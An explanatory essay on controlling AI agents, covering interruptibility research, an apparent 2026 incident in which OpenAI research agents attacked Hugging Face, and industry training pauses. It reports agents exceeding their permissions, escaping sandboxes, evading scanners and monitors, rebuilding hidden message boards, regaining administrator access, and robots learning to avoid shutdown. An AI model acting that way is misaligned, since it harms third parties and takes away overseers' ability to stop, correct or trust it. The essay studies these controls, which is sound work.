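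For a developer worried about misalignment, the game's main weakness is that it assumes the robot wants what the human wants. Suppose a misaligned agent values the action at 10 whatever the human thinks of it. The agent learns nothing about its own goals from her decision, and if she would stop it a fifth of the time, waiting lowers its expected payoff from 10 to 8. Even a well-meaning robot may have no reason to wait if it can learn what the human wants another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. In the first example, if it could get complete information without reducing its payoff, this would be worth 8, the same as waiting. The game is a good argument for trying to build agents that are unsure of their goals, but if that fails, the developer still needs controls outside the agent.

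### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that is at first indifferent to its off switch might learn to avoid being shut down. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner considers the outdoor work more important. A robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable it instead.

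The owner could delete the interrupted runs from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. The warehouse robot, for example, would learn only from dry days.

They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The robot should then learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and moves the estimate towards

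$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. This rule uses the best next action even when an operator has forced the robot to take a different one, so interruptions don't lower the estimate. A similar method called Sarsa uses the next action the robot really took, which makes whatever led to a forced stop look worse. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning already has the property they want, and that Sarsa gains it if the update replaces the forced action with one the robot would have chosen itself.

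The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, so the stop signal can't take effect every time, which would matter in an emergency. In one version, the probability that it takes effect at step $t$ is about $1 - 1/\ln t$, or 93% after a million steps. Each step is a separate chance, so the signal would fail twice in a row only about 0.5% of the time. That may be acceptable for a robot in training, but a developer will want a more dependable stop for an agent in use, and can get one by controlling the harness.

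It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether developers could easily adapt policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind. A deployed model with frozen weights can't learn from a stop, but it can record one in its notes. For example, an agent might write that the manager interrupts it whenever it contacts a supplier, and a later run could use the note to avoid the manager.

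They also left open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should prepare for these by leaving its work in good order, so it has to take them into account without trying to prevent them.

### The Hugging Face attack

In the attack on Hugging Face, recognising the problem took OpenAI much longer than starting to act on it. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, 2026, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20. The technical report that OpenAI later published describes earlier warnings:

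| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
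| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the incident |
| July 19 | A further alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and began containing them |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
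| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down one more saved version from the same family |

July 20 was 55 days after the first sighting and 23 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI overlooked or did not act on several warnings. In June, the responders traced the alert to the right test and found the message board. They could have ended the run then but saw no need to.

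The delay matters because agents work quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 3,900 a day. Some of the agents' code ran on Hugging Face's machines, but the models directing the attack ran in OpenAI's own tests, so ending those tests would have left the attack without direction.

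A developer has no reason to use its control over agents until it knows that they are its own. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

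OpenAI first tried to contain the agents by revoking their credentials on July 5, but by July 8 agents had built a new message board in the same kind of service. OpenAI had trained the model behind them while the first board existed, so the model may have learned the habit in training. On July 19, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access, which they could have done even if OpenAI had ended every earlier run.

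The cleanup began on July 20. In the first hours, responders shut down six groups of processes that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that served as the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked network access, rebuilt systems and contacted outside companies. The search for remaining versions of the model continued for another nine days.

This was one incident, and the agents were research systems running without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later ran its automatic reviewer on records from the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. With that reviewer in place and staff ready to act on its warnings, OpenAI might have stopped the agents much sooner. But the company already knew what kind of attack to look for, and the reviewer might do less well on an unfamiliar one.

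### When the weights are public

OpenAI could restrict access to the model from the incident because it held the weights. It isolated the saved versions in restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. A developer that has published its weights can't do this.

An organisation that runs a published model can still limit the number of agents, revoke their passwords and rehearse shutting them down. If its agents misbehave by accident, it can stop them as well as any developer, provided it has prepared. Stopping agents is harder when their operator wants them to continue, because others must then find the machines or cut off the services the agents use.

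A model's size affects how difficult that is. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so keeping it all in fast memory requires at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, but many can rent it, and the company that rents it out can close a customer's account. No such company is involved if a model is small enough to run on a home computer.

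Published weights can also help defenders during an attack, because defenders who run a model themselves can decide what to analyse with it. A hosted model might refuse to analyse malicious code because the code looks much the same whether the person asking wants to understand it or use it. SANS asks organisations whether they could quickly switch to computing they control if their usual AI provider refused to process evidence from an incident.

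The effect of a developer's limits beyond its own machines depends on how soon someone publishes an equally capable model. Suppose a developer offers a model that is very good at finding security flaws, but only with a monitor on every action. If someone publishes a model that matches it six months later, software makers will have had six months to find and fix flaws with the monitored model before anyone can use an equally capable one without a monitor. After that, the developer can still stop every agent it runs, but someone who wants the same ability without a monitor can use the published model.

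## What these controls cost, and whether developers use them

Developers are more likely to keep using these controls if they lose little by doing so. Some of the clearest measurements of that loss come from a set of puzzle games, on which models score far higher when they can keep more of their earlier work.

### The price of forgetting

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer actions. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

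The official harness was part of the reason. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

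OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and compacted a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With this harness, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Forgetting is expensive here because the model has to work out the game again before every move. Suppose it takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning to understand the rules and 1,000 to choose a move, and a game lasts 100 moves. A model that keeps its reasoning uses

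$$5{,}000 + 100 \times 1{,}000 = 105{,}000$$

tokens, while one that starts afresh each time uses $100 \times 6{,}000 = 600{,}000$, nearly six times as many. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did find that the model spent less time thinking before each action once it could see its earlier thoughts.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from memory alone, because OpenAI changed two settings together and the official harness already gave the model some memory. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. A model trained to work from short notes might lose much less. OpenAI was also recommending its own interface to customers, though François Chollet of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, welcomed the work. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*,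 he accepts that companies may use different settings as long as they report those settings and the cost.

### Notes that people can read

ARC Prize ran its own comparison in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep during a game. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, with the costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

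| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
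| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, OpenAI's context management raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. The scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so they are not a like-for-like comparison.

The bottom row suggests that preserved reasoning can't be the whole explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. If the no-reasoning setting really turns hidden reasoning off, there was little to preserve, and most of the gain probably came from something else, such as a fuller record of the conversation. In the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. That could be noise, or a model that can't reason privately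 may put more of its thinking into the notes it can keep.

Both versions of Astra had a memory, so the comparison is between short notes that anyone can read and a richer record that outsiders can't. That comparison matters to a developer that wants to check what its agents remember. Even the readable notes were hard to follow, because Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. A patient reviewer with the game open could decode such entries, but probably not thousands of pages of them.

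These results are also about memory within a game. A developer could let a model keep everything until the game ends and then delete it, which would preserve the clean start that matters for testing. The research agents described earlier are a better guide to the effect of that deletion, since clearing their state between tasks slowed them down but barely affected their final results. ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted actions, so the same slowness would look like a lack of ability there.

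### The price of watching

Monitoring seems to use far less computing than forgetting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the runs it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. A competitor that left the monitor out would save a sixth of the total. That saving is a real temptation, but it is small next to the sixfold difference in output tokens on the puzzle games. On these figures, a developer would much rather monitor an agent that remembers than run one that forgets.

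False alarms are another drawback. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the company's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cybersecurity defense, and that this can happen when an agent simply runs for a long time. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops.

If models have interests, these controls may also wrong them. Clearing an agent's memory might destroy something that matters to it, and a developer that stages thousands of threatening situations to see how a model reacts might be mistreating it each time. Pope counts it as an advantage that developers can lie to an AI without losing anything, but someone who thinks the AI could be wronged would disagree. The objection is weaker against pausing, since a developer that keeps the weights and the saved state can resume later.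 The objection is a reason to run no more of these tests than the developer needs, but it doesn't show that a developer should give up control over a model that might be dangerous.

### Do agents outcompete tools?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the pressure to give up control comes from more than the drawbacks of individual safeguards, because an AI that only does calculations to support people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than one that acts on its own. Gwern's reason is that every problem is fundamentally one of choosing actions and learning from the results.

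Suppose a bank wants to know whether a company can repay a loan. A tool answers from the documents someone picked for it. An agent can find that one subsidiary's accounts are missing, request them, run a calculation to check a suspicious figure, and stop when further reading no longer seems worthwhile. Deciding what to read and how long to think are also actions, and a system that practises them should give better answers, even if the bank only wants an answer.

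Companies' behavior fits this argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But much of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no actions. How much acting adds to that ability depends on the work. It might add a great deal when investigating a company's accounts and almost nothing when translating a letter.

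Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a comment in an online discussion, quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". But he says he knows of no persuasive argument that general agents are worth more than an equally capable set of systems with bounded tasks. The comment adds that anyone who can build an aligned agent could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. If so, the risk that somebody will turn tools into agents is not a weakness specific to Drexler's approach.

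Gwern and Drexler disagree less than their use of the word "agent" implies. The bank's agent could choose its own documents and run its own calculations, yet still finish within two hours and then lose its memory. Gwern's argument explains why the bank would want the agent to act during those two hours. To show that the bank also needs the agent to persist, Gwern would need evidence that what it learns from one loan makes it much better at the next, and that the bank couldn't write those lessons down. The puzzle games don't provide this evidence, though they do suggest that a company which clears its agents' memories during a task will lose to one that waits until the task is done.

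### The pauses of 2026

Stopping a model altogether is the most expensive control, since a halted model does no work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped or delayed some of their own work since the spring of 2026:

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed July 20 | A long-running model got around its restrictions | Internal use of that model | Not stated | Use of other models |
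| OpenAI, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Some training of the latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, evaluations and customer products |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Products already on sale |
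| Anthropic, from November | No incident | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and customer products |

#### A long-running model

The model in the first row could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, so that it could post its results on GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack. In another case, it split a credential in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it.

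OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity, including a command that timed out before it could kill every process the model had permission to kill.

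OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious problems in the first several weeks. This is close to what Pope had in mind, because the company could halt the model, recreate the earlier situations and test a remedy before restoring access. OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly and the model didn't always attempt the same thing, so the repetition was inexact. The remedy covered only one model. OpenAI published its account on July 20, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

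#### August

In response to the attack, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

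Part of the pause fulfilled an earlier commitment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pause development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that on August 7 the company decided it could no longer rule this out for Astra. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security standard, and it moved safety research to the more secure systems first.

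OpenAI also now expects on-call teams to pause a run if the monitor reports a likely breach of an important security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue after the June alert about the Hugging Face agents would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

Anthropic told reporters at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November the company said it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave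 models internet access.

#### September

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model triggered the next pause on September 20 by finding a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on October 1.

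During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and blocked the models' internet access before restarting.

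The public learned of the restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this.

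OpenAI has since made research runs easier to stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that can halt any run within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. If the system fails, models can't run until it is working again.

#### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because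 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Amodei also announced a limit on running existing models. For 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, Anthropic won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It also cites a METR study which found that AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Two weeks without any AI help would therefore lose the company about one week's progress. The real loss should be smaller, because it can still use its older models.

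Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of both measures. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, so outsiders can't check that the company moved it. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay a month earlier, as a risk to investors, in the documents for its stock market listing. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides what counts. That could be hard to decide, because a model that gets better at finding security bugs may also get better at writing code in general.

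The article nevertheless accepts that the delay was real, because a company can face legal consequences for making a false statement to investors. There are other signs that the delay set Anthropic back. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research will make up for only some of the lost time.

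### Do developers stop when they are alarmed?

This record can be read as encouraging. After the June security alert, OpenAI took 23 days to contain the agents behind it. In September, it paused training on the day of the escape, if its own count of an 11-day pause is right. That pause and the earlier two-week pause both fell in the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, so some of OpenAI's most important training was halted for about a third of that time. A company that cared only about speed would have kept training while it fixed the flaws.

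The other reading is that developers stop late, partly and briefly. Each of OpenAI's pauses came after a model had got around its restrictions, and some related work continued each time. Both companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume or how long to wait. They also kept releasing products. Anthropic launched new models ten days before its stock market listing, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Exame, drawing on interviews by Axios, reports that by then employees of both companies were finding some unreleased models harder to control and were discussing whether to keep such models inside the company or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

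These readings are mostly compatible. Developers have stopped when they were alarmed, but in the summer it took a lot to alarm OpenAI. Monitoring and the 30-minute rule address this directly, and The Insider reports that OpenAI credits its monitor with catching the September escape. Faster detection is a more convincing reason to expect better behaviour than any statement of principle, because it doesn't depend on how worried executives are.

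The companies' promises about the future are weaker. Tech Trenches says an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The November delay has no such condition, which is an improvement, but it commits Anthropic to little after January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as saying that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. He considers even the industry's highest standards "woefully inadequate".

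A longer pause would be a harder test of these promises. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a fictional company that discovers dangerous goals in its best model and spends weeks trying to remove them. The new versions pass their tests, but the model can tell that it is being tested, so nobody knows whether the repair worked. By then the company's lead has shrunk to a month and everyone wants to release something. This differs from the real pauses so far, in which OpenAI could find a flaw in a sandbox, patch it and see that the same escape no longer worked. If the flaw is in the model's goals, a company may have no comparable way to know when to restart.

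All the pauses also either stopped internal work or delayed a release. None switched off a product already in use. If a fault appeared in an agent that thousands of businesses relied on to pay invoices and answer patients' questions, stopping it would harm those businesses immediately, and they would complain long before anyone could prove the danger was real.
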